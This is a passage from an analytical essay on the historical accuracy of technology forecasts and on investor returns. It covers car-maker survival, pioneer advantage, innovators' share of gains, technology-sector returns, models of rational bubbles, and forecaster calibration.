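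The gap in accuracy between forecasts about information technology and those about physical effects appears at either scoring threshold and is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti say its causes are far from obvious. It may exist at least partly because some of the information technology forecasts were very safe. One, from a book published in 2000, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and could not explain the difference from their data.

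### What the forecasters missed

A list of forecasts can score well and still leave out the technologies that mattered most. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work and of most similar studies. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is a rare attempt to count these omissions and to score market size as well.

In 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose 40 "breakthrough technologies" that its editors said would soon have a profound impact on the economy. Funk checked their yearly sales about a decade later, except for seven that were too vague to look up. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed data storage. Fourteen had less than $100 million. Funk also found eight technologies above $10 billion that the magazine had never picked,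 including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the magazine. Funk chose the eight omissions from the business press, with hindsight, and counted only technologies introduced after 2003. Smartphones qualify because he dates them from the iPhone in 2007, although Nokia's came years earlier. The score also depends on when it is calculated. Natural language processing, which the editors picked in 2001, had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion when Funk checked, several years before ChatGPT. Anyone repeating the exercise now would probably count natural language processing among the editors' best choices.

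*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical changes. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field made none. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change.

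### Progress that comes in jumps

A trend that is reliable over decades may be little help in forecasting the next year. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by roughly the best 1% of products. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and consecutive years of such advances as one episode.

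Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. In the three years beginning with an advance, the first step brought an average of 79% of the total improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. A capability that improves tenfold in a decade grows by an average of 26% a year, but if the growth comes in three jumps, a forecaster who knows that average will still be wrong about each year's growth nearly every time.

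M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the jumps. They used 204 capabilities and made predictions for each year from 2005 to 2023 using only data from earlier years. A simple model used four facts about a capability's history, such as the time since its last advance. A second model added 20 measures of the market, including the number of products on sale and competition between manufacturers. Adding the market measures made the ranking of likely advances worse in 15 of the 19 years. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at between 30% and 40%, one happened 10% of the time, which is about the average for all capabilities in all years.

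Their method makes progress look more step-like than it is, because they define the best level reached so that it can never fall, and some years have too few products to measure. They did not test how many one-year episodes smooth but noisy progress would produce. They also had no prices or sales figures, which might predict advances better than product counts do. Their sample is narrow, covering only parts for electronic devices. The finding is compatible with learning curves, which describe an industry's costs over many years, but it is a reason not to use a long-run curve to predict the year of a particular advance.

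### Amara's saying

People who write about technology often quote Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future in California, who said that people expect too much of a new technology in its first years and too little of it over the long term. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, though Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when Amara said it. The idea is older, since the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called a similar sentence "a modern maxim" in 1965.

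Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives a plausible reason for it. Designers overlook the dull obstacles that slow a new product, such as purchasing rules, training and incompatible equipment. Later, thousands of firms find ways round them and build on each other's work, with results nobody could have planned. After the file-sharing service Napster disrupted the music business, for example, it took about two decades of new devices, licences and payment systems to produce today's streaming.

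The S-shaped curve of diffusion suggests another reason. Suppose a technology's adoption follows this curve with a growth rate r of 0.5 and reaches half of its eventual users after ten years, while forecasters expect the number of users to rise in a straight line and reach its maximum after twenty. They forecast 25% of eventual users after five years, when the actual share is 8%, and 75% after fifteen years, when it is 92%. Their forecasts are too high early and too low later, which is Amara's pattern. This result depends on the forecasters being right about the eventual number of users. If they set that number far too low, their forecasts will be too low at every date, and if they set it far too high, their forecasts can be too high at every date.

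Forecasts for mobile phones and solar power were too low at both short and long range, while long-range forecasts for nuclear power were far too high.

The scoring studies do not support Amara either, at least on dates. Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues had found the same in their sample. But this evidence has a serious gap, because an event that has not happened has no date and cannot be counted as late. Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, only 236 had come true and could have a timing error. If those split evenly and the other 187 were all premature, about 72% of the forecasts were too optimistic. The real share must be lower, since some of the 187 were about things like population or economic output, which it makes little sense to call "late". Still, forecasters were probably more optimistic than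 the even split suggests.

Dates are also only a proxy for the size of a technology's effect, which is what Amara's saying is about. A proper test would compare forecasts of the same quantity, made at the same time, for a near date and a distant one, and would include technologies that failed. None of these studies does this. The saying fits the 1999 forecasts of online shopping, but there is little evidence that it holds generally, and people mostly apply it to technologies they already know succeeded.

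### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner, the research firm whose smartphone forecasts were badly wrong about Symbian, has published a more detailed version of the same idea since 1995. In its "hype cycle", expectations for a new technology rise sharply to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Each year Gartner places dozens of technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach the plateau.

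The curve's vertical axis shows expectations but has no unit, so it is hard to prove that a technology has been put in the wrong place. People have checked whether technologies move along the curve as it predicts. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies up to 2016 and found that over 50 of the more than 200 technologies appeared in only one year. Very few could be followed from the peak into the trough and out of it. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

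Both counts are imprecise, since Gartner sometimes renames technologies or drops them because they have become ordinary. But both indicate that the full cycle is uncommon, as does other evidence. American mobile phone subscriptions rose every year from 1984 to 2000 without any trough. Nuclear power had a peak and a trough but stayed far smaller than expected. In Goetzmann and colleagues' count of stock market booms, far more continued than collapsed, which also suggests that a peak is hard to recognise at the time.

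The curve implies that a technology in the trough will recover, but if *The Economist*'s estimate is about right, most do not. An investor who buys into one because they trust the curve could lose a lot of money.

### Why there is so little data on winners

Almost none of these studies score whether a forecast picked the right winners, mainly because the old lists seldom name any. Kahn and Wiener forecast that businesses would use computers, but not which companies would supply them. Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored which country built a system. Funk measured total sales in each market, so Apple's and Nokia's smartphone sales count equally. The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, is a small exception, and it lists backing the right trend but the wrong company among its common mistakes.

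These studies did not score investors' returns either, and none of the tests in the table accounts for the price an investor would have paid.

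## Which firms and investors gained, across many technologies

Most firms in a new industry fail, and customers usually get most of the value that the survivors create. Even so, investors who bought American technology shares as a group in the late 1990s and kept them have beaten the market. These findings can all be true because a firm's survival, the value it keeps and the return on its shares depend on different things.

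### Which car makers survived

The United States had 272 car makers in 1909 and 9 in 1941, although the market for cars grew strongly. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces all 725 companies that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. Ford and General Motors made 38% of American cars in 1911 and, together with Chrysler, more than 80% after 1930. Someone who foresaw in 1909 that cars would replace horses would still have had to choose among 272 companies, nearly all of which later disappeared.

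Klepper tested whether a company's background predicted how long it would last. The table gives his estimates, which control for when and where each company started.

| Background | Companies | Yearly risk of closing, compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|
| The company already made other products | 120 | 34% lower |
| A founder had run a company in another industry | 108 | 39% lower |
| A founder had worked for or started another car maker | 145 | 43% lower |
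| None of these | 352 | – |

Closely related experience helped more. Companies that had made carriages, bicycles or engines had a risk 56% below that of the inexperienced group.

Suppose a new, inexperienced company has a 20% chance of closing each year, roughly what Klepper's estimates imply. About 11% of such companies would last ten years. If the yearly risk were 43% lower, about 30% would. Investors could have nearly tripled their chance of picking a survivor by checking the founder's previous job, but about 70% of the companies they picked would still have closed within ten years.

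Founders of car companies did best if they had previously worked for a leading car maker. Those who came from the industry's largest producer had about a 60% lower risk of failure than otherwise similar founders, while those from undistinguished car makers had little advantage. Olds, Cadillac, Buick and Ford all started in or near Detroit between 1901 and 1903, and their former employees founded 22 more car companies. Ten of the twelve later Detroit companies that became leading producers descended from these four.

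Early entry also helped, but the advantage took years to appear. Young companies failed at similar rates whenever they started. But by age 15, those that had entered by 1904 had a yearly risk of failure 76% lower than those that entered after 1909. Klepper argues that large companies gain most from better production methods. An improvement that costs $100,000 and saves $10 a car pays for itself after 10,000 cars, so a company that sells 500 a year can't afford it. Companies that started early had more time to grow large enough to benefit.

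The effect of experience is probably somewhat exaggerated. Klepper put a company in the inexperienced group when the historical record showed no relevant background, and companies that closed within a year or two tend to leave thin records. Survival is also an incomplete measure of success, because a small company can last for decades without mattering much. *Scaling Production*, a re-examination of Klepper's work on Detroit, notes that his account relies mainly on survival.

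The right kind of experience also differs between industries. Television manufacturing had a similar shakeout, but established radio manufacturers won and start-ups did poorly. In lasers, companies kept entering and leaving, and early entrants gained no lasting advantage. An investor applying Klepper's findings to smartphones would have favoured companies that already made phones or computers. That would have excluded most newcomers, but it would not have helped the investor choose among Nokia, BlackBerry and Apple.

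### Pioneers and early leaders

Until the 1990s, most research found that the first company to sell a new product kept a large share of the market, typically around 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the data overstated pioneers' success. The main databases covered only companies that had survived, and relied on those companies' own accounts of their history. In one database, 52% of businesses called themselves pioneers.

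Golder and Tellis instead identified the first company to sell each product from articles and books, written where possible when the product was new. They studied 50 product categories and could compare pioneers with later companies in 36. They also identified an "early leader" in each category, the company with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
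|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling the product under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share around 1990 | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or 5 years in categories that began after the Second World War. In those later categories, a pioneer typically led for only five years, often while sales were still small. Trommer's Red Letter, a light beer, came out 14 years before Miller Lite, and MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM.

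Klepper's finding that early car makers did better is compatible with these results, because his earliest group covers a whole decade. Ford entered in 1903, eight years after the industry began and after at least 69 other companies. In cars, as in most of Golder and Tellis's categories, the eventual leaders entered early but were not first.

This doesn't show that waiting is a good strategy, because Golder and Tellis chose the early leaders for their success. The table leaves out companies that also waited 13 years and then failed. An investor would have had to recognise the early leader before its sales took off. The study also measured market share rather than profit, and a pioneer may have paid its owners well before it closed. The early leaders' success didn't always last either. IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005, and Kodak, the leader in cameras, filed for bankruptcy in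 2012.

### How much of the value innovators keep

Even successful innovators keep only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovating firms in the United States kept about 2.2% of the total gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices.

Nordhaus could not observe the gains from each invention, so he inferred innovators' share from productivity and profits across American business outside farming. In a fully competitive market, an innovation that cuts costs by $10 also cuts the price by $10, and the innovator earns no extra profit. If the innovator can hold off competitors for a while, the price falls by less and profits rise above the normal return on capital. Nordhaus compared those extra profits with productivity growth to estimate how much of the gain innovators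 kept.

He estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain and that competition reduced this share by about 20% a year. A simplified calculation shows how this leads to his result. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth $100 / 0.10, or $1,000. The innovator gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that, which is worth $7 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23, or 2.3% of the total. If competition reduced the profits by only 5% a year, the innovator would keep 4.7%.

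The percentage is uncertain. It depends on what counts as a normal return on capital, because Nordhaus treats only profits above that level as a reward for innovation. Productivity also grows for reasons that no company could charge for, such as better education and publicly funded research, so companies may have kept a larger share of the gains from their own inventions. His data end in 2001, before Google, Apple and Facebook earned most of their profits. The estimate is also an average, and a company with a strong patent or a product that everyone else uses can keep a far larger share than a maker of solar panels, whose customers can easily switch to another brand.

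Still, even if the true share were ten times the estimate, innovators would keep only about a quarter of the gains. This matters to investors because they can easily mistake a technology's value to society for what its makers will earn. An investor who correctly forecast a technology's total benefits, but expected companies to keep 10% of them when they kept 2%, would value those companies at five times what they were worth.

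### Whole sectors since 1900

Railways fell from 63% of the American stock market's value in 1900 to less than 1% now, yet railway stocks have beaten the market over that period. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) report in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that railways also did better than their newer competitors. About 80% of the market's value in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct, including textiles, iron and coal.

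An industry can shrink as a share of the stock market and still reward its shareholders, because much of their return comes from dividends. Suppose railways are worth $63 in a market worth $100. They never grow, and each year they pay out profits equal to 10% of their value. Meanwhile other companies expand and new ones sell shares, until the whole market is worth $6,300. Railways are now 1% of the market, but their shareholders have earned 10% a year. If investors had expected railways to decline and paid less for the shares, the same dividends would have given them a higher return.

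However, by 1900 American railways were an established industry that had already been through its worst failures. In the mid-1890s, bankrupt companies operated about a quarter of the country's track. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the people who paid to build the railways, as well as the British shareholders who lost money in the 1840s. It shows that a mature industry in decline can be a good investment, but it doesn't show how investors in a new industry fare.

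Technology shares are a better test of that. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn’t equate with bubbles* (2026) quotes the Yearbook's finding that technology shares returned 14.1% a year over the last 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the American market. At those rates, $1 grows to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Someone who bought the technology sector in March 2000, at the peak of the internet boom, would still be ahead of the market.

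Technology shares can beat the market over 25 years and still do terribly in the first decade. Someone who bought them in March 2000 had to hold on through the Nasdaq's 78% fall, and anyone who had borrowed to buy, or needed the money in 2002, could not. Their lead over the market must also be smaller since March 2000 than over the full 29 years, because they rose much faster than other shares between 1997 and 2000.

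The end date also favours technology. The figures run to the end of 2025, when a few companies made up a larger part of the American market's value than at any time in at least a century, according to Dimson and colleagues. But technology shares would have to fall by about 65% relative to the market to erase the lead they built over 29 years.

### Why most shares did worse than the average

A sector can do well even if most of its companies lose their shareholders' money. Suppose ten start-ups each sell $100 of shares. Ten years later nine are worthless and one is worth $2,594. Someone who bought all the shares has turned $1,000 into $2,594, a return of 10% a year, but nine out of ten people who bought shares in only one company have lost everything.

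Real share returns are similarly lopsided. In 2018 the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder published a study of about 25,300 American companies whose shares traded between 1926 and 2016. Together they made their shareholders roughly $35 trillion more than the same money would have earned in Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of that gain, and 90 companies accounted for half of it. More than half of all shares earned less over their lifetimes than Treasury bills.

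Over 40% of shares beat Treasury bills, so the study's result doesn't mean that 96% of shares were bad investments, as people sometimes think. The other 96% of companies included many good investments, whose gains were only large enough to offset the losses on the rest. The study also measures gains in dollars, so a large company counts for more than a small one with the same percentage return.

The lopsidedness comes partly from compounding. A share can lose at most 100%, but its gain has no limit, and one that grows by 20% a year for thirty years ends up worth 237 times its original price. An investor who owns shares in only a few companies will therefore probably miss the ones that raise the average, as happened to people who bought Pets.com and Webvan but not Amazon.

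Investors who buy a whole sector don't have to pick winners, but they can still overpay for every company in it. The strategy also failed for investors who bought shares across the British electrical sector in 1882, because the companies that would dominate electricity were mostly American and German, or did not exist yet.

Cambridge Judge Business School quotes the Yearbook's advice to "shun neither new nor old industries", because investors don't consistently err in one direction. That is a sensible reading of returns since 1900, but it doesn't help investors decide whether prices are too high on a particular date.

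### How rational prices can rise and collapse

The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, in work including *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, have shown two ways in which sensible investors could cause share prices to rise and then collapse, so this pattern does not prove that investors were foolish.

The simpler one, from their earlier work, is that uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. In the dividend formula that Campbell applied to British railways, a share is worth D / (r − g), its dividend divided by the required return minus the growth rate. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives an example with a dividend of $1 and a required return of 10%. If growth is certain to be 5%, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $11.11 at 1% growth and $100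 at 9%, so its expected value is $55.56.

A price based on such a calculation is very sensitive to news. If the chance of fast growth slips from 50% to 40%, the value falls 16%, to $46.67. As investors learn how fast the company will grow, the extra value that came from uncertainty disappears. But the formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that 9% growth could continue for ever. It stops working if growth reaches the required return.

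Their 2009 model adds the adoption of the technology by the whole economy. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will raise productivity or lower it, so people try it on a small scale and learn from the results. They adopt it everywhere only if the expected gain in productivity is at least

−ln(1 − κ) / A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

where κ is the share of existing capital that they lose by converting to the new technology, A is roughly the number of years left in which to benefit, γ measures how much people dislike risk, and σ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. Suppose converting costs 10% of capital, A is 10 and γ is 4. If σ is 2 percentage points, people need to expect a gain of at least 1.7 points a year. If σ is 4 points, they need to expect 3.5. Waiting to learn more can therefore be sensible even when the technology already looks promising, and this is another reason why productivity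 gains arrive late.

Good news about the technology raises share prices, but it also makes it more likely that the whole economy will adopt it. If that happened, investors could no longer offset the risk with other holdings, so they demand a higher return, which lowers prices. In the formula above, if growth stays at 5% and the required return rises from 8% to 10%, a share with a $1 dividend falls 40%, from $33 to $20, although nobody expects the company to earn less.

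Prices rise at first because the good news outweighs the higher required return, then fall when the reverse becomes true. Both moves are steepest for the companies using the new technology. Investors in the model can't profit from this pattern because they don't know in advance which technologies the economy will adopt. If a technology fails to catch on, its risk never spreads to the whole economy and the pattern doesn't appear. Historians see the pattern repeatedly because they study the technologies that succeeded.

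### How well the model fits the evidence

Pastor and Veronesi tested the model on the internet and on early American railways. One of its main predictions is that the beta of new-technology shares, which measures how strongly they move with the wider market, rises sharply as widespread adoption becomes likely. The Nasdaq's beta doubled between 1997 and 2002. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, as the network spread westward. Another prediction is that new-technology shares and other shares both fall, but new-technology shares fall further. The railway data fit this too, as railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34% between June 1853 and October 1857.

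The estimates of railway companies' betas are very imprecise, because the researchers never had usable monthly returns for more than five of these companies before 1848 and calculated each beta from only 36 months of prices. The 1857 crash also coincided with a banking panic. The researchers note that share prices had started falling before the panic, but a general financial crisis could still explain part of what they attribute to the adoption of railways.

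Pastor and Veronesi acknowledge that their explanation is also incomplete. People in the model invest almost nothing in a new technology before adopting it, so the model cannot explain why companies laid so much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. It also leaves out investors with false beliefs, although many people who funded those cables wrongly believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Pastor and Veronesi accept that irrational behaviour may have contributed to such booms, but doubt that it fully explains them, because irrationality alone would not obviously make beta rise.

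The model is a good reason not to infer from a price chart that investors were irrational, but it doesn't show that investors in any particular boom behaved rationally.

### When a technology produces a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch took a different approach and asked why some technologies produced bubbles when others, just as important, did not. From their comparison of 58 innovations, and the 30 more recent ones they used as a check, they identified four factors that make a bubble more likely:

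- **Uncertainty** about how well the technology will work, who will pay for it and which companies will profit.
- **Pure plays**, meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology and whose shares the public can buy.
- **Novice investors**, who have little experience of earlier booms.
- **A persuasive story** about how the technology will change the world.

American radio had all four in the 1920s. Nobody knew at first how broadcasting would make money, RCA stock was a fairly direct way to bet on it, and many Americans were buying shares for the first time. Aviation was similar, especially after Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 gave investors a dramatic reason to believe in it.

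Some technologies produced no bubble partly because investors couldn't easily buy a pure play, meaning shares in a company focused on that technology. DuPont announced nylon in 1938, and women rushed to buy the first nylon stockings. But DuPont also sold paint, dyes and explosives, so anyone who bought its shares because of nylon was mostly investing in other products. The early telephone was exciting and its future was uncertain, but Bell sold its shares privately, which kept most novices out.

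By 2025 Goldfarb was giving AI the highest possible score on these factors, but a high score is weaker evidence of a bubble than it seems. Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble already includes novice investors and a persuasive story, so the bubbles they identify should have both. Uncertainty and pure plays are more informative because they are not part of the definition, but judging how uncertain people were about a technology is easier after a crash than before one.

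The Railway Mania of the 1840s fits the framework poorly. It had uncertainty, a persuasive story and hundreds of companies that only built railways, but experienced businessmen supplied much of the money. An investor who treated a crowd of novices as the warning sign would probably have thought railway shares were safe.

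## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all six cases, informed people correctly expected the technology to spread but did much worse on most other parts of the forecast. The table rates the expectations of British investors in 1845 and 1882, internet forecasters in 1999 and 2000, the phone industry in the early 1980s and in 2000, nuclear planners in the mid-1970s, and the IEA from 2010 to 2014. For solar winners, it uses investors' favourites in 2008. "Late" means the technology arrived later than expected.

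| Case | Direction | Size | Timing | Use | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Right | Too high | Late | Partly right, but expected longer trips | Mostly wrong, as new lines earned little |
| Electricity | Right | Too high | Late | Right on lighting, missed how factories would gain | Wrong |
| Internet | Right | Too high | Late | Right on shopping, missed which ads would pay | Mostly wrong |
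| Mobile | Right | Far too low for phones, too high for early data | Phones early, mobile internet late | Partly right, but missed texting | Wrong |
| Nuclear | Right, except for breeders | About ten times too high | Late or never | Right | Partly right, on France |
| Solar | Right | Far too low | Early | Right | Wrong |

Four of these technologies are in the table because they succeeded, so the direction column is not a success rate. The verdicts on use are more informative. Planners correctly predicted how nuclear and solar power would be used because both produce electricity, which customers already knew how to use.

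### Why direction is easier than timing

A forecaster can often judge direction from a trend that has already lasted for years, such as the falling cost of solar panels. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) derives a limit on how fast a technology can improve if its industry's revenue is to keep growing, and finds that every technology in its database stayed within the limit. For a learning curve with steadily growing production, the limit is a halving of cost with each doubling of cumulative output, because revenue would shrink if costs and prices fell faster. The cost of solar panels fell 23% per doubling, so panels could get much cheaper while their makers' revenue kept rising.

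A technology can also usually succeed in several ways. Suppose five designs each have an independent 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, although anyone who backs a particular design will probably lose. But if all five would fail for the same reason, the chance that any of them works is only 40%. Nuclear power was closer to the second case, since every kind of reactor needed low construction costs and fast-growing demand for electricity.

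Timing is harder to forecast than direction because it depends on the slowest complementary investment. If a technology needs four such investments, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all four are ready is 0.8^4, or 41%. A forecaster who checked them one at a time would find each probably on schedule and could miss that the technology as a whole would probably be late.

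The economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to communications. They had some reason to refuse, since lasers were of little use to telephone companies without good optical fibre, which did not exist in the early 1960s. The first transatlantic fibre cable opened in 1988 and could carry 40,000 conversations, compared with 138 on the best cable of 1966.

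Complements to the same invention can also arrive decades apart. By Rosenberg's account, cheap electricity in the 1880s led almost immediately to new ways of making aluminium, while the electric motor took far longer to become common. Sometimes nobody can predict what the missing technology will be. Evans cites the inventor Hiram Maxim, who wrote that in the late nineteenth century he had solved every problem of powered flight except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for their power, and Maxim could not have planned on the petrol engine.

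The old technology may improve in the meantime. Kapoor and Adner (2016) argue in *Right Tech, Wrong Time* that a new technology takes over quickly when its complements are ready and the old one has little room to improve. Their *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* tested this on ten changes of technology, between 1972 and 2009, in the machines that print circuits on chips, and found strong support. Rosenberg notes that between 1850 and 1880, as steamships were improving, builders of wooden sailing ships adopted better hulls and machinery that cut crews by two-thirds. He admits that the timing may be a coincidence, and he chose his examples for their importance rather than at random.

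Mobile phones and solar panels arrived earlier than forecast partly because they worked with existing networks. The first mobile phone could call every existing telephone, and a solar panel could feed the grid. Customers could also buy phones and panels in small units, which wasn't possible with reactors.

### Why use and winners are harder still

People discover many uses of a technology only after they have it. Rosenberg reports that Guglielmo Marconi expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to send private messages by radio. When somebody proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of that industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions and later used them for more than 20 different conditions.

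Rosenberg's explanation is that people judge inventions by their primitive early forms. It was reasonable to think the world needed only a few computers in the late 1940s, when a computer filled a large room and depended on 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. To foresee office computers, a forecaster had to predict decades of improvement and then imagine what people would do with the better machines. People also tend to see a new technology as an addition to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, Americans thought of railways as feeders for the canals.

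Forecasting winners requires predicting what rivals will do, which standard customers will settle on and who will still have money after a crash. The American companies RCA and Ampex pioneered the video recorder but gave up before they had a product households could use. Sony and Matsushita then made thousands of small improvements and took the market. A winner can also come from another industry. Communications satellites had excellent prospects until the 1980s, when optical fibre took much of their expected business.

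Some winners do not exist yet when investors have to choose. Gwern imagines someone who knew in 2000 that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion by 2010. This person could not have bought shares in Facebook, which did not exist. They might later have bought shares in Google because it owned a social network called Orkut, and made a good return for reasons unrelated to Orkut. Buying every listed company in an industry doesn't help if a private company takes all their customers.

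### How the probabilities multiply

A forecast of the whole story is much less likely to come true than any of its parts. Suppose a forecaster has a 90% chance of being right about direction, a 40% chance of being right about timing if the direction is right, and a 25% chance of naming the winner if both are right. These numbers are invented. The chance of getting all three right is

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.09, or 9%.

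Becoming certain about direction would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the chance of naming the winner would raise it to 18%. An investor who is already fairly sure that a technology will matter therefore gains little from more evidence that it will. The calculation leaves out size, use and share prices.

People often find a story more believable when it is more detailed. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more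 likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension. A prospectus that explains step by step how a company will dominate its market may persuade investors in the same way, although each added step makes the forecast less likely to come true.

### Four differences between the cases

Investors in railways, electric lighting, online shops and 3G licences paid for growth that came late, and many ran out of money before it arrived. When growth came early, some of the losses fell on those who had stayed out, such as AT&T, which had to buy its way back into mobile phones. These losses are easier to overlook because a company doesn't go bankrupt from missing an opportunity. Investors in solar manufacturers lost money even though growth came early, because competition pushed prices down as fast as costs.

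Railway lines, fibre-optic cables and Insull's power stations stayed useful whatever happened to the people who had paid for them. Iridium, a satellite phone network that failed under its original backer, Motorola, later found a market, and a second generation of its satellites began launching in 2017, according to Gwern. The electrical companies of 1882 left almost nothing, and half-built reactors were worth very little. When an asset stays useful, society has not wasted all the money, even if the first investors are never repaid.

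Debt determined how far the losses spread. Suppose a company buys $100 million of cable that turns out to be worth $60 million. If shareholders provided all the money, they bear the whole $40 million loss. If they provided $20 million and banks lent the rest, the shareholders lose everything and the banks lose $20 million, so the banks may then lend less to companies outside the cable business. Most dot-coms had raised money by selling shares, so their failures mainly hurt shareholders. Cable companies had borrowed much more. Britain's railway financiers of the 1860s, Insull's holding companies and Washington State's nuclear programme also relied heavily on debt, and their lenders lost money too.

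Measuring demand beforehand was of limited help. Counts of stagecoach passengers predicted railway demand well in the 1830s but badly in the 1840s, when several companies competed for the same passengers. Nuclear planners had good data on electricity use, but growth in use slowed. Early mobile phone companies could count business travellers, but not the teenagers who would want a cheap phone. Bidders for 3G licences had nothing comparable to count. Existing demand is a good guide only if the price, the number of competitors and the growth rate stay roughly the same.

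### Is the pattern true by construction?

The pattern may seem to follow from logic alone, because a forecast that a technology will spread by 2005 cannot be more likely to come true than a forecast that it will spread at some point. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off in which coarse judgments are more likely to be accurate but less informative. Some forecasts are too coarse to score, and Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives this as one reason it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts.

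The objection is correct about the order of the scores, since forecasters had to do at least as well on direction alone as on direction and timing together. It also means that a low score is not proof of low skill. Someone choosing at random among America's car makers in 1909 had at best about a 3% chance of picking one that survived to 1941, so a forecaster who was right 10% of the time would have done about three times as well as chance. Conversely, a forecaster who is right about direction 90% of the time may have no skill if 90% of technologies at that stage go on to spread.

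A fair test therefore needs questions of similar difficulty. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) points out that asking who will be president of the United States in 25 years would give sceptics an easy win. Asking which company will lead a new industry in 25 years would do much the same. It is fairer to ask whether the company that leads when sales take off will still lead decades later, because that question, like one about direction, has only two possible answers. Even on that question, predicting that the leader would stay ahead would have been only slightly more reliable than a coin toss in Golder and Tellis's product categories.

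Forecasts of equal precision can also differ greatly in accuracy. Gartner's April 2011 forecast of smartphone market shares was about one percentage point off for the iPhone and about 18 points off for Windows. Kott and Perconti found a large gap in accuracy between forecasts about information technology and those about physical effects when they scored both by the same rule. A slightly wider range would not have made the 1975 nuclear forecast correct, because the top of the range would have had to be 15 times the bottom to include the actual capacity.

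After allowing for precision, the most important question is whether forecasters knew how uncertain they were. A precise forecast is not a mistake if the forecaster gives it a suitably low probability. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a course on expert judgment, shows how to score precision and calibration separately. In an example about Dutch eating habits, experts estimated five quantities, giving for each a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One expert's narrow ranges contained it once, and another's wide ranges contained it four times. The first expert scored much higher for informativeness but was right 20% of the time instead of the claimed 90%.

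Few old technology forecasts came with probabilities, so the best evidence on forecasters' confidence comes from economics. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports a study of 16,559 forecasts made since 1968 in an American survey. Forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares forecasters' errors in the same survey with the uncertainty they stated. One to two years ahead, the typical error was 1.4 to 2 times what forecasters expected. Less than a year ahead, they were slightly too cautious. The survey's questions were no more precise at the longer horizon, so precision can't explain the change. The long-range result is fairly clear for economic growth but could be due to chance for inflation.

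The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that narrow, wrong guesses need not show overconfidence, because people want their answers to be useful as well as likely to be right. This may excuse some of the technology forecasters, who had to publish a number. It doesn't explain the economic survey, in which forecasters had to spread their probabilities over a set of ranges and could have shown their doubts without making their answers less useful.

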